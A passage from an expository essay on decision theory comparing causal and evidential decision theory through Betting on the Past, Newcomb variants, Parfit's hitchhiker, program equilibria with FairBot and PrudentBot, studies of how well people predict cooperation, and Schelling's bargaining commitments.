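| Bet 2 | Wins 1 | Loses 10 |

The agent is certain of determinism, the view that the laws and the state of the world at any one time fix everything else that happens. She is also certain that she cannot influence the past or the laws. A follower of CDT therefore gives P the same probability *p* under both acts:

Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

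Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 comes out better by 9 whatever *p* is, so she takes it. But given determinism, P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. Taking Bet 1 therefore guarantees that P is false and that she loses 1. If she had taken Bet 2, P would have been true and she would have won 1. A follower of EDT compares −1 with 1 and takes Bet 2.

The case needs no predictor, and the act correlates perfectly with the past. Bet 1's advantage depends entirely on the wins and losses of 10, which can never occur.

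### Lewis's small miracles

CDT recommends Bet 1 because of how it determines what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. On David Lewis's account, one considers the possible worlds where she makes the other choice and picks the one most like the actual world. Under determinism, no such world can share both the actual past and the actual laws. Lewis keeps the past the same until shortly before the act. He then allows a small miracle, a minor breach of the actual laws (a few extra neurons firing in her brain, say), and lets the laws hold from then on. He makes an exception for backward causation, where the earlier effects of the act may vary too.

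Suppose the agent takes Bet 1 and loses 1. In the nearest world where she takes Bet 2, yesterday was just as it was in the actual world. The actual laws lead from that state to Bet 1, so P is still false and she loses 10. On this account, she was right to take Bet 1. Similarly, an agent who takes Bet 2 and wins 1 would have won 10 with Bet 1.

The account works for ordinary purposes. When we say that a driver would have missed the cyclist if she had braked, we don't add that her childhood would also have been slightly different. In Betting on the Past, though, the agent knows that no miracle will occur. Under her theory, she must choose by comparing what she will get with what she would get if the laws failed.

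Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, hold that if she had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. On this view, if she had taken Bet 2, yesterday would have been a little different, P would have been true and she would have won 1. This solves Ahmed's case, but Kment shows that the problem returns if P is changed slightly. In Kment's version, P refers directly to yesterday's actual state and is the claim that the laws, whatever they are, lead from that state to Bet 2. On Dorr's approach, the laws would be the same whichever bet she took, and the state named in P is the same by definition. So the truth of P does not depend on her choice, and CDT again recommends Bet 1.

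Ahmed also describes a bet on a law. An agent is confident that L, a deterministic law, is true, and all she wants is to say something true. It seems obvious that she should assert L, but with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT never ranks asserting L above denying it, however confident she is. Suppose she asserts L and L is true. In the nearest world where she denies L, the past is the same but her act is different, which is possible only if L is false there. Her denial would therefore also have been true.

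### Causalist replies

James Joyce defends the causal verdict in a variant of Betting on the Past in which the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. He argues that if determinism holds, only one act is open to her, so she has no real choice. She should therefore compare the bets assuming that determinism is false, and on that assumption Bet 1 is better.

Kment responds with the example of a bet on whether determinism is true. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. An agent who is almost sure of determinism, but who considers only the possibility that it is false, will bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Kment also doubts Joyce's premise, since the past might determine what someone does by determining that she makes a genuine decision to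 do it.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson accept that the agent should take Bet 2, and amend CDT to allow it. In their view, she should ignore a possible outcome of an act if she is certain that the act could bring it about only by breaking the actual laws. That excludes winning with Bet 1 and losing with Bet 2, so the remaining payoffs are −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2.

The amendment works only when an outcome is completely ruled out. Kment adds a coin that someone tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet can win or lose without any breach of the laws, so the agent ignores nothing and calculates as before:

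Bet 1: 0.6*p* + 0.4

Bet 2: 0.6*p*

The amended theory ranks Bet 1 above Bet 2. But if the agent takes Bet 1, P is false and she wins only on heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins on tails, which has a probability of 0.6. The case where the agent asserts a law needs another amendment, and Sandgren and Williamson suggest, as one option, that it is not a genuine decision.

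### Weighing the theories by how far the past settles the act

Kment thinks CDT goes wrong by asking what an act would cause. Suppose pressing a button would make the world better, but Mary is certain to press another button a few minutes later with the same result. Pressing the first button would cause the improvement, yet there is no reason to press it, because the world will improve anyway. Kment instead evaluates an act by how things would turn out given all the facts that the agent's decision does not affect. These include the laws and, under ordinary causation, the whole past.

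An act may be incompatible with the facts the agent cannot affect. If the past and the laws guarantee that she will take two boxes, no possible world has the same past and laws but has her take one. Kment therefore tells her to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts she cannot affect. If those facts determine what she does, one-boxing is compatible with them only if she in fact takes one box. Assuming that it is compatible then amounts to assuming that she one-boxes, which is how EDT evaluates the act. If the facts leave both acts open, the assumption adds no information, and she should evaluate the act as CDT does.

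When she is unsure, she takes an average. Let D say that the facts she cannot affect determine whether she does A, and let ◇A say that A is compatible with those facts. Then

U(A) = P(D | ◇A) × (value of A by EDT, given D) + P(not D | ◇A) × (value of A by CDT, given not D)

In Betting on the Past she is certain of D, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem the answer depends on what she believes about herself. Suppose she thinks that there is a 50% chance that the past determines her choice, that she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the past determines her choice, there is only a 50% chance that it leaves one-boxing possible. Assuming that one-boxing is possible therefore lowers her confidence in D from 1/2 to 1/3, and the same holds for two-boxing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the values are

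One-boxing: 1/3 × 990,000 + 2/3 × 500,000 ≈ 663,333

Two-boxing: 1/3 × 11,000 + 2/3 × 501,000 ≈ 337,667

The evidential advantage of one-boxing is so much larger than the causal advantage of two-boxing that a weight of just over 0.1% on D is enough for the theory to recommend one-boxing. With these payoffs, it recommends two-boxing only to an agent who is almost certain that the past leaves her choice open.

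The theory also has to reject dominance as a general principle. Kment argues that Betting on the Past already gives a reason to restrict dominance, because Bet 1 is the wrong bet even though it pays more whether P is true or false.

A harder objection concerns near-determinism. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of her two acts a probability of 0.9999 but does not guarantee it. Both acts are then compatible with the past, so one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she becomes certain that the past guarantees her act, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000. It seems odd that such a small change in her beliefs should matter so much. Kment says that the agent's confidence that the box is full if one-boxing is possible also jumps at this point, from 0.5 to 0.99. That is correct, but it only shows where the theory produces the jump in values. Anyone who finds that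 jump implausible can take it as a reason not to evaluate acts on the assumption that they are possible.

### Evidence and the meaning of "cause"

Price questions whether causation and evidence can conflict in the way both sides suppose. His argument begins with Lewis's principle that a person who knows the chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident that it will happen. Lewis made an exception for people with direct news of the outcome, for example from a crystal ball, who should rely on that news instead.

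Suppose an agent must take a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for correctly guessing heads and $50 for correctly guessing tails. Given the coin's 50% chance of each outcome, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. But a reliable informant says that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Heads is then worth $1 and tails $49.50, and by Lewis's rule about chance she should follow the tip. Now suppose she can also decline the bet. The tip is only about how the coin will land if she bets, and Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities that depend on the act in this way, so it uses the 50% chance and recommends heads. Yet the option to decline a free bet shouldn't affect which way she ought to bet. Lewis thought such cases were harder than Newcomb's problem and set them aside.

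Ned Hall suggested that chance is whatever would guide a perfect judge of the evidence, so a reliable tip changes the chances themselves. Price extends this idea to causation. He proposes that B causally depends on A if and only if an expert deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as making a difference to the probability of B. The agent in Newcomb's problem should treat one-boxing as evidence that the box is full, so on his account its contents causally depend on her choice. CDT then recommends taking one box, as EDT does.

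Price expects the complaint that he is winning the argument by redefining "cause", but his recommendation doesn't depend on the new definition. He says that someone who prefers a notion of cause that doesn't always match the evidence may keep it, but should follow the evidence when the two conflict, as Lewis did with chance. A two-boxer can reply that Lewis's exception was about what to believe, while the dispute here is over whether to act on evidence about things one cannot cause.

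The smoking lesion seems to be a counterexample to Price's proposal, since it would be absurd to say that a woman can cause herself not to have the lesion by refusing a cigarette. Price agrees that this is absurd but denies that his proposal implies it. He relies on the tickle defence. If her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, there is no evidential link for the proposal to treat as causal. But that defence fails in XOR blackmail, so the proposal seems to imply that the owner can rid her house of termites by paying.

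### Control over the past

Some philosophers claim that people can control the past even without backward causation. Suppose an agent is a deterministic computer program, and someone makes an exact copy of her on Monday. On Friday she and the copy are in separate rooms with identical inputs, and each has a whiteboard. Whatever she writes, the copy writes too. She could not make the two boards differ, however inventive she was, even if someone offered her ten million dollars to do it.

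Suppose a second copy has been in storage since Monday, where nobody could touch it. If someone later runs it on the Friday inputs, it will also write what she wrote. So there was already a fact on Monday about what the program would write on Friday, and on Friday she could decide which fact that was. She did not change it, because it was never anything else. But in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that sense either, and people still decide what to have for dinner. The argument concludes that if people control the fixed future, they also control this part of the fixed past.

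The argument relies on compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even though the past determined it. Opponents argue that a free agent in a deterministic world would have to be free to choose the past, which is impossible. Defenders of control over the past agree that such an agent would have to be free to choose the past, but deny that this is impossible.

An agent can also test whether she controls something by trying to break its correlation with her choices. If Dummett's chief tried this, the link between his dancing and the men's courage would probably not survive. The link between the whiteboards survives anything the agent can do with the inputs she has, though a coin toss from outside the program could break it. In the same test for the smoking lesion, a woman would live many trial lives and refuse to smoke in all of them. Refusing gives her no control over the lesion if she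 still has it in some of those lives, but it looks less foolish if she never has it. When people merely resemble each other, the correlation may disappear as soon as they start experimenting, which makes the claim of control much weaker.

The main objection is that only one outcome was ever possible. Suppose the program and its copy are in a prisoner's dilemma and both defect. A defender of control says that if the program had cooperated, its copy would have too. But the program was always going to defect on those inputs, so "if it had cooperated" assumes a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that the copy would still have defected. On this view, joint cooperation was no more possible than cooperation by one of them alone.

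The objection also applies to ordinary choices. If determinism is true, a walker who left her umbrella at home could not have taken it, given the past and the laws of nature, but she still had reason to compare the two options. She did not know which one she would choose, and she settled it by deliberating. The program is in the same position until it finishes deciding.

That reply justifies comparing the options but leaves open what to hold fixed in the comparison. A follower of CDT can again appeal to Lewis. A small miracle in the agent's room would make her cooperate but leave her copy defecting, so she still does better by defecting. Defenders of control think she should suppose that the program gives a different output wherever it runs. A breach of physical law in one room would not bring that about, and supposing it raises FDT's unsolved problem about impossible outputs again.

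## Gains and losses from being predicted

A copy of an agent makes the same choice as the agent because it runs the same program. But most of those who respond to her choice before she makes it are predictors, who act on some model of her.

The model can be crude or detailed. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist has tested two hundred people and forecast all but one of their choices correctly. The psychologist might have studied the agent's childhood, or might know of a gene that determines her choice. The difference is irrelevant under CDT, because the agent cannot affect the forecast either way, but it may matter under FDT. A forecast based only on a gene is arguably a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion problem. If so, she has no more reason to give up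 the $1,000 than she would have to give up smoking in that problem.

Being predicted also differs from having committed oneself, because a predicted agent still has all her options when she chooses. She benefits only because others expect her not to use some of them.

### Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the second box holds the million only if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, two policies are worth comparing:

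One box if it is full, both if it is empty: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Both boxes whatever she sees: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

If the predictor is right with probability *q*, the first policy is better whenever *q* exceeds 1,000/1,999, or about 50.025%. This threshold is lower than the 50.05% for a closed box because the one-boxer can see when the predictor has wrongly left the box empty, and she then takes the $1,000.

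As before, followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes if they saw the million. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the box empty.

A follower of EDT therefore expects $990,000 when the box is closed, since she takes only that box, but $11,000 when it is open. She would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided that the predictor takes the blindfold into account. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, on the principle that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. But that principle is reliable only when nobody else responds to what she knows. In ordinary games, a player can lose by being well informed if her opponents know that she is. A follower of EDT can admit that seeing into the box costs her money and still hold that she should take the extra $1,000 once she has seen the million.

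Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. Suppose that being left in the desert would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 and can detect lies with 99% accuracy, but he cannot make her pay once they reach town.

Paying in town: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

Refusing in town: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

Adding 1,001,000 to each figure gives 990,010 and 11,000, the same values as in the transparent box problem. Being left in the desert corresponds to finding the box empty, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind.

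According to both CDT and EDT, she should refuse to pay once she is in town. Paying causes nothing good, since the rescue is over. It is not good news either, because she already knows she is safe and would learn only that she is $1,000 poorer. If she can work this out in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there.

Many people nevertheless think that the traveller should pay and that the agent with the transparent boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing explains this, because death stands out in the traveller's story and money in the other, and because a traveller who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved her life. Anyone who would pay only out of gratitude or honesty can consistently take both boxes, since the predictor has done her no favour. Someone who would pay because payers get rescued has no such reason to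 treat the two cases differently.

The equivalence also requires the traveller to predict her own behaviour correctly. A lie detector tests whether she believes her promise, whereas the predictor with the boxes forecasts what she will do. A follower of CDT who has never thought about the matter might sincerely expect to pay, get her ride, and then see no reason to pay once she is in town.

### Resemblance and reciprocity

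In the twin prisoner's dilemma nobody forecasts anything, and the two choices match only because the players reason in the same way. To see why followers of CDT defect and followers of EDT cooperate, take the common payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* and the other player with probability *q*, she can expect

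1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*

A follower of CDT treats *q* as fixed, so raising *p* always lowers the total. She therefore defects, and since her twin does too, each gets 1. A follower of EDT substitutes *p* for *q*, since the two are equal, which gives 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This is highest when *p* is 1, so both cooperate and each gets 3.

Exact copies are an extreme case. Suppose instead that two strangers from distant civilisations play once and will never meet again. Each can either accept a 1% risk of her own death, which counts as cooperating, or impose a 2% risk on the other, which counts as defecting. A player might have three separate reasons to cooperate:

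- Kindness (K) is how much she values the other's survival relative to her own.
- Correlation (C) is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does, simply because they think alike.
- Reciprocity (R) is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does because the other forecasts her choice and responds to the forecast.

Cooperating costs her 1%. It spares the other a 2% risk, which is worth 2% × K to her, and it raises the chance that the other spares her the same risk by C + R. So she should cooperate if 2% × (K + C + R) is more than 1%, which means that

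K + C + R > 0.5

With K at 0.1, C at 0.05 and R at 0.4, no single reason is strong enough to justify cooperating, but the three together are. In general, if cooperating gives the other player X times what the cooperator gives up, the sum of K, C and R has to exceed 1/X. In the version of the twin problem with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, X is 1,000, so a correlation of just over 0.001 is enough. For the same reason, EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

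The condition is meant for followers of EDT or of an evidential version of UDT. A follower of CDT counts kindness but gives no weight to correlation. She counts reciprocity only if the other player might be predicting her by simulating her, because then she might be the simulation, in which case her choice would cause the prediction. Suppose she faces the closed box and thinks there is a probability *s* that she is a simulation whose choice determines what the predictor puts in it. If she wants the real agent to be rich, one-boxing gains 1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses 1,000 with probability 1 − *s*. CDT then recommends one-boxing if *s* is more than about 0.001.

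Correlation and reciprocity are hard to separate cleanly. People's habits for dealing with strangers contain rough forecasts of how strangers behave. Someone may have inherited a tendency to be kind because her ancestors kept meeting kind people. Her kindness today is then partly a response to what people like the other player tend to do, even though she has not thought about this particular person. One could count everything fixed before the players began to think as correlation and everything after as reciprocity, but the starting point would be arbitrary.

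The difference between correlation and reciprocity still matters in practice because they have different weaknesses. Correlation is fragile between people who are not copies of each other. If the other player always cooperates, their acts match whenever the agent cooperates, but the agent would have lost nothing by defecting. Reciprocity can work between players who are not alike, but the other player must forecast well and reward those she expects to cooperate. If she cannot tell the agent from 99 similar people, one more cooperator among the hundred raises her confidence in each of them by only 0.01. In the game with the risks of death, the agent then accepts a 1% risk to reduce her own danger by 0.02%. The reductions for all hundred people add up to 2%, so the exchange is worthwhile only if the agent cares about the others in her group.

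### Programs that read each other's code

Reciprocity seems to lead to a regress. If each player cooperates only when she expects the other to cooperate, each has to forecast a forecast of her own forecast. Researchers have made the problem exact by having each player submit a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs an act. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could do better by changing only her own. Submitting a program also commits the player, since she cannot step in later, but the other program's act depends on what it can work out about hers.

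The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee each described it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

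Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a general result, which is stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). A set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their strategies independently and it gives each player at least her minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. The theorem assumes that the available programs always finish running. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minimax value is 1, and mutual cooperation gives each player more than that, so it qualifies.

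These equilibria are brittle. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break one, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Looser comparisons of text can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway.

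#### Proving that the other will cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that reason about what their opponents will do. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard formal theory of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot and get cooperation in return.

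It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, because each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, settles the matter. It states that if a system of this kind can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then it can prove φ itself. Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. The argument has three steps:

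1. By its design, FairBot cooperates with itself if there is a proof that it does.
2. Peano Arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves φ, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different formal systems. It assumes that each program can read the other's code exactly and search all possible proofs. A version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

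FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against the unconditional cooperator, and is as safe from exploitation as FairBot. The second proof requires a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because Peano Arithmetic has no proof that the defector cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects means proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that any statement has no proof amounts to showing consistency, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do for itself.

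Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) later made these results more exact in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by specifying a proof system and checking their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also settled an open problem about two programs with a fixed limit on proof length. DupocBot, a bounded FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

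The proof relies on symmetry. Nothing in the system distinguishes the symbols for cooperating and defecting, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Therefore one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the two must choose opposite acts. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. CupodBot gets the worst payoff because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and it cannot find one for DupocBot even though DupocBot will defect.

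#### Running the other program

Proofs are hard to find when the other program is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without running its opponent with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. Two of these programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without running its opponent. With ε at 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average. A program that always defects would get 5 from this one 5% of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so a player gains nothing by submitting it.

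The method fails with more than two players. A program that simulates two others starts up to two new simulations at every step, and for small ε the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that such programs can reach any achievable set of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than her minimax value.

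Without shared random numbers, the result no longer holds. In their example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the others can detect this and hire a lawyer three-quarters of the time, but they cannot coordinate when, so both have lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The defecting pirate then averages 10.75, and no other response by these programs keeps her average below about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that no simulation-based program can recover Tennenholtz's full theorem without shared randomness, though theirs can when each player's act adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff.

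*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to interpret the other side's program approximately. This avoids the search for proofs, but a program that relies on an approximate interpretation lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

#### How much the other has to see

All the proofs above assume that each program can read or run the other. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only probabilities over what the opponent's program might be. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but performs whatever act she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria, in which nobody randomises between programs, lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's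 dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Suppose each player can test the other's program on a list of sample cases, but the real game is recognisably different from all of them. A program could then cooperate in every test and defect in the game. To earn cooperation, a player has to let the other see something that would have been different if she were going to defect. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs became more common. They leave open whether more transparency helps in general.

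### Opponents who predict

Being predicted is a disadvantage when the other player wants the agent to do badly. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar to her if they differ. If he can predict her choice with accuracy *q*, she loses an average of 2*q* − 1 dollars per round, which is 20 cents at 60% accuracy and 98 cents at 99%. She can reduce her average loss to zero by tossing her coin instead of choosing, because foreseeing the toss does not help him guess how the coin will land.

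Gibbard and Harper introduced the story of Death in Damascus into decision theory. It has the structure of matching pennies, but with higher stakes. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man the next day. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from very reliable forecasts of where each person will be. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting for him there.

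Suppose survival is worth 1,000 and Death is right 99% of the time. EDT values each city at 10, because the man has a 1% chance of surviving in either. CDT's advice is unstable. If he assigns probability *p* to Death being in Aleppo, fleeing there is worth 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and staying is worth 1,000*p*. As he becomes inclined to flee, he gains evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so *p* rises and staying looks better. As he becomes inclined to stay, the reverse happens. He can settle only where *p* is 0.5 and each city seems worth 500.

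Now suppose that for a price of 1 he can let a coin decide, and that Death cannot forecast the coin. Half of those who use the coin survive, compared with 1% of those who choose for themselves, so the coin seems clearly worth the price. But a follower of CDT who has settled at *p* = 0.5 values the coin at 500 − 1 = 499 and each city at 500, so he declines it. Arif Ahmed has used a similar case to argue against CDT. A defender can reply that Death is already in one city or the other, so if the man is 50% confident of each, no method of choosing can improve his chances. This reply is correct given his beliefs, but he also knows that 99% of people who choose for themselves die.

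Some predictors harm only people who are likely to give in. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and always does $10,000 of damage if he isn't paid. He threatens a person only if he predicts that she will pay, and his predictions are right 99% of the time.

Policy of paying: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 lost on average

Policy of refusing: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lost on average

Once a blackmailer's threat has arrived, CDT and EDT both recommend paying if nothing else depends on the victim's response. A blackmailer who knows that his victim follows either theory will therefore threaten her nearly every time. Refusing costs less on average than paying, although a refuser who is threatened by mistake loses $10,000 when she could have lost only $1,000.

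A policy of refusing is better only if the blackmailer predicts well. With these figures, he has to be right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. Below that, he threatens too many refusers by mistake. If the damage were $1,000,000, he would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. If he threatens everyone regardless of what he expects, refusing prevents no threats. So "never give in to threats" is poor advice against a careless blackmailer, and a person has more reason to follow it the better the blackmailer knows her. For the hitchhiker, a policy of paying is better if the driver predicts even slightly better than chance.

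### How well people predict one another

Oesterheld says in the interview that people have nothing quite like source code for others to read. But psychologists have tested how much strangers can learn from people's faces, voices and reputations.

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let students talk in groups of three for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The students knew about the game and could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce a promise. Each then chose privately how to play against each of the other two and predicted what each of them would do. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right about 81% of the time. Predictions of defection were right about 57% of the time, although only 26% of all choices were defections. In *We Can See Inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) again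 found predictions better than chance when people had met face to face and knew the game was coming.

People are much worse at detecting lies from statements alone. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures suggest how large R could be between strangers. The 1993 results imply that students expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. If students had cooperated exactly when they expected the other player to, R would have been about 0.3. That is below the 0.5 needed when cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up, but it is enough when the other player gains at least three and a half times as much as the cooperator gives up. For Parfit's hitchhiker, paying is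 the better policy even if the driver predicts correctly only 54% of the time. Paying then loses 460,540 on average, while refusing loses 540,000.

The estimate of 0.3 is probably too high for someone who is still deciding. The students may have relied on signs such as friendliness, which correlate with cooperation but would not have changed if a friendly person had decided at the last moment to defect. If so, a follower of EDT who already knows how friendly she seems gets little further evidence from her choice about what the students expected.

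## Gains and losses from binding commitments

The hitchhiker who would otherwise refuse to pay in town can still get a ride if she makes a binding commitment before she leaves the desert. She can still be free to refuse, as long as refusing would cost her more than paying. Suppose she gives the driver a watch worth $1,500, which he will return when she pays. In town, refusing would cost her $1,500 and paying would cost her $1,000, so paying is rational according to both CDT and EDT.

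In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz uses "binding" for the stronger case, in which the later self carries out the plan like an automaton, without making a decision. Schwarz can therefore accept that an agent who knows of Newcomb's problem before the prediction should bind herself to one-boxing, and still deny that anyone can rationally decide to take one box. The hitchhiker with the watch does decide, but her options have different payoffs than before. Someone who merely resolves to pay still has all her options, with their payoffs unchanged.

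### Why fewer options can be worth more

An extra option does no harm to an agent whose outcome depends only on her own choice and on natural events such as the weather, because she can ignore it. But it may harm her if another person's actions depend on what he thinks she would do with it. Schelling (1956) based an account of negotiation on this point in *An Essay on Bargaining*.

Schelling's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. The seller would accept $16,000 if he had to, but he knows that she would pay more. Suppose she makes an enforceable bet with a third party that she will forfeit $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. She still gains $4,000 by buying at $16,000, but at any higher price the forfeit would exceed her gain, so she would rather walk away. The seller can now take $16,000 or keep the house. She only has to show him the bet,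 without deceiving him, because it has changed her incentives.

If the seller never learns of the bet or doesn't believe in it, the buyer has given up her flexibility for nothing. The seller may also try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release her and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests that betting with many people would help, since the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

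The buyer must also commit before the seller does. Schelling imagines a culture where the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever first attaches them to a price wins. If the two sides bargain by letter and the words take effect on signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. A person known to be unreachable by letter has an advantage, because no letter can deter him from committing himself.

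Real negotiators rarely have such clean devices. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would accept much less than $2, so that they risk losing their positions if they give way. Governments can point to a legislature that will not meet in time to change their instructions. Others stake their reputation, which works only if outsiders can see both the first demand and the final settlement. Schelling notes that neither side may know how strong these commitments are.

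### A game with and without commitment

In the following game, Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row gets 1 more from up than from down, whatever Column does. She gets 2 more if Column plays right than left, whatever she does. Column prefers left against up and right against down. If they choose at the same time, Column can work out that Row will play up, so he plays left and she gets 2. Up and left is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

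If Row visibly binds herself to playing down before Column moves, he plays right and she gets 3. She gives up 1 to bring about a move that gains her 2.

She can do better still by binding herself to a random choice. If she will play down with probability *d*, Column expects 1 − *d* from left and *d* from right, so he is willing to play right once *d* reaches 0.5. Row then gets

4(1 − *d*) + 3*d* = 4 − *d*

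At *d* = 0.5 this is 3.5, provided that Column, who is indifferent at that point, breaks the tie in her favour. If she can't rely on that, she can set *d* at 0.51 and get 3.49.

This commitment requires more of the device, which must show Column the odds but not the result. If he saw the coin land, he would play left against up and right against down, and Row would average 2.5. The device must also stop Row from overriding the coin, because once Column had chosen right, she would always prefer up.

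Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that being able to commit to any mixture gives a player at least as much as she would get in equilibrium when both choose at once. If Column breaks ties in Row's favour, Row can commit to the mixture she plays in her best Nash equilibrium. Every act that Column might play in that equilibrium is a best reply to her mixture, and her equilibrium payoff is an average over those acts. At least one of them gives her the average or more, and Column will choose one at least that good for her. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, had shown that the tie-breaking rule matters only in special games. In other games, the leader can usually get the reply she wants by changing the odds slightly, as Row does by moving from 0.5 to 0.51.

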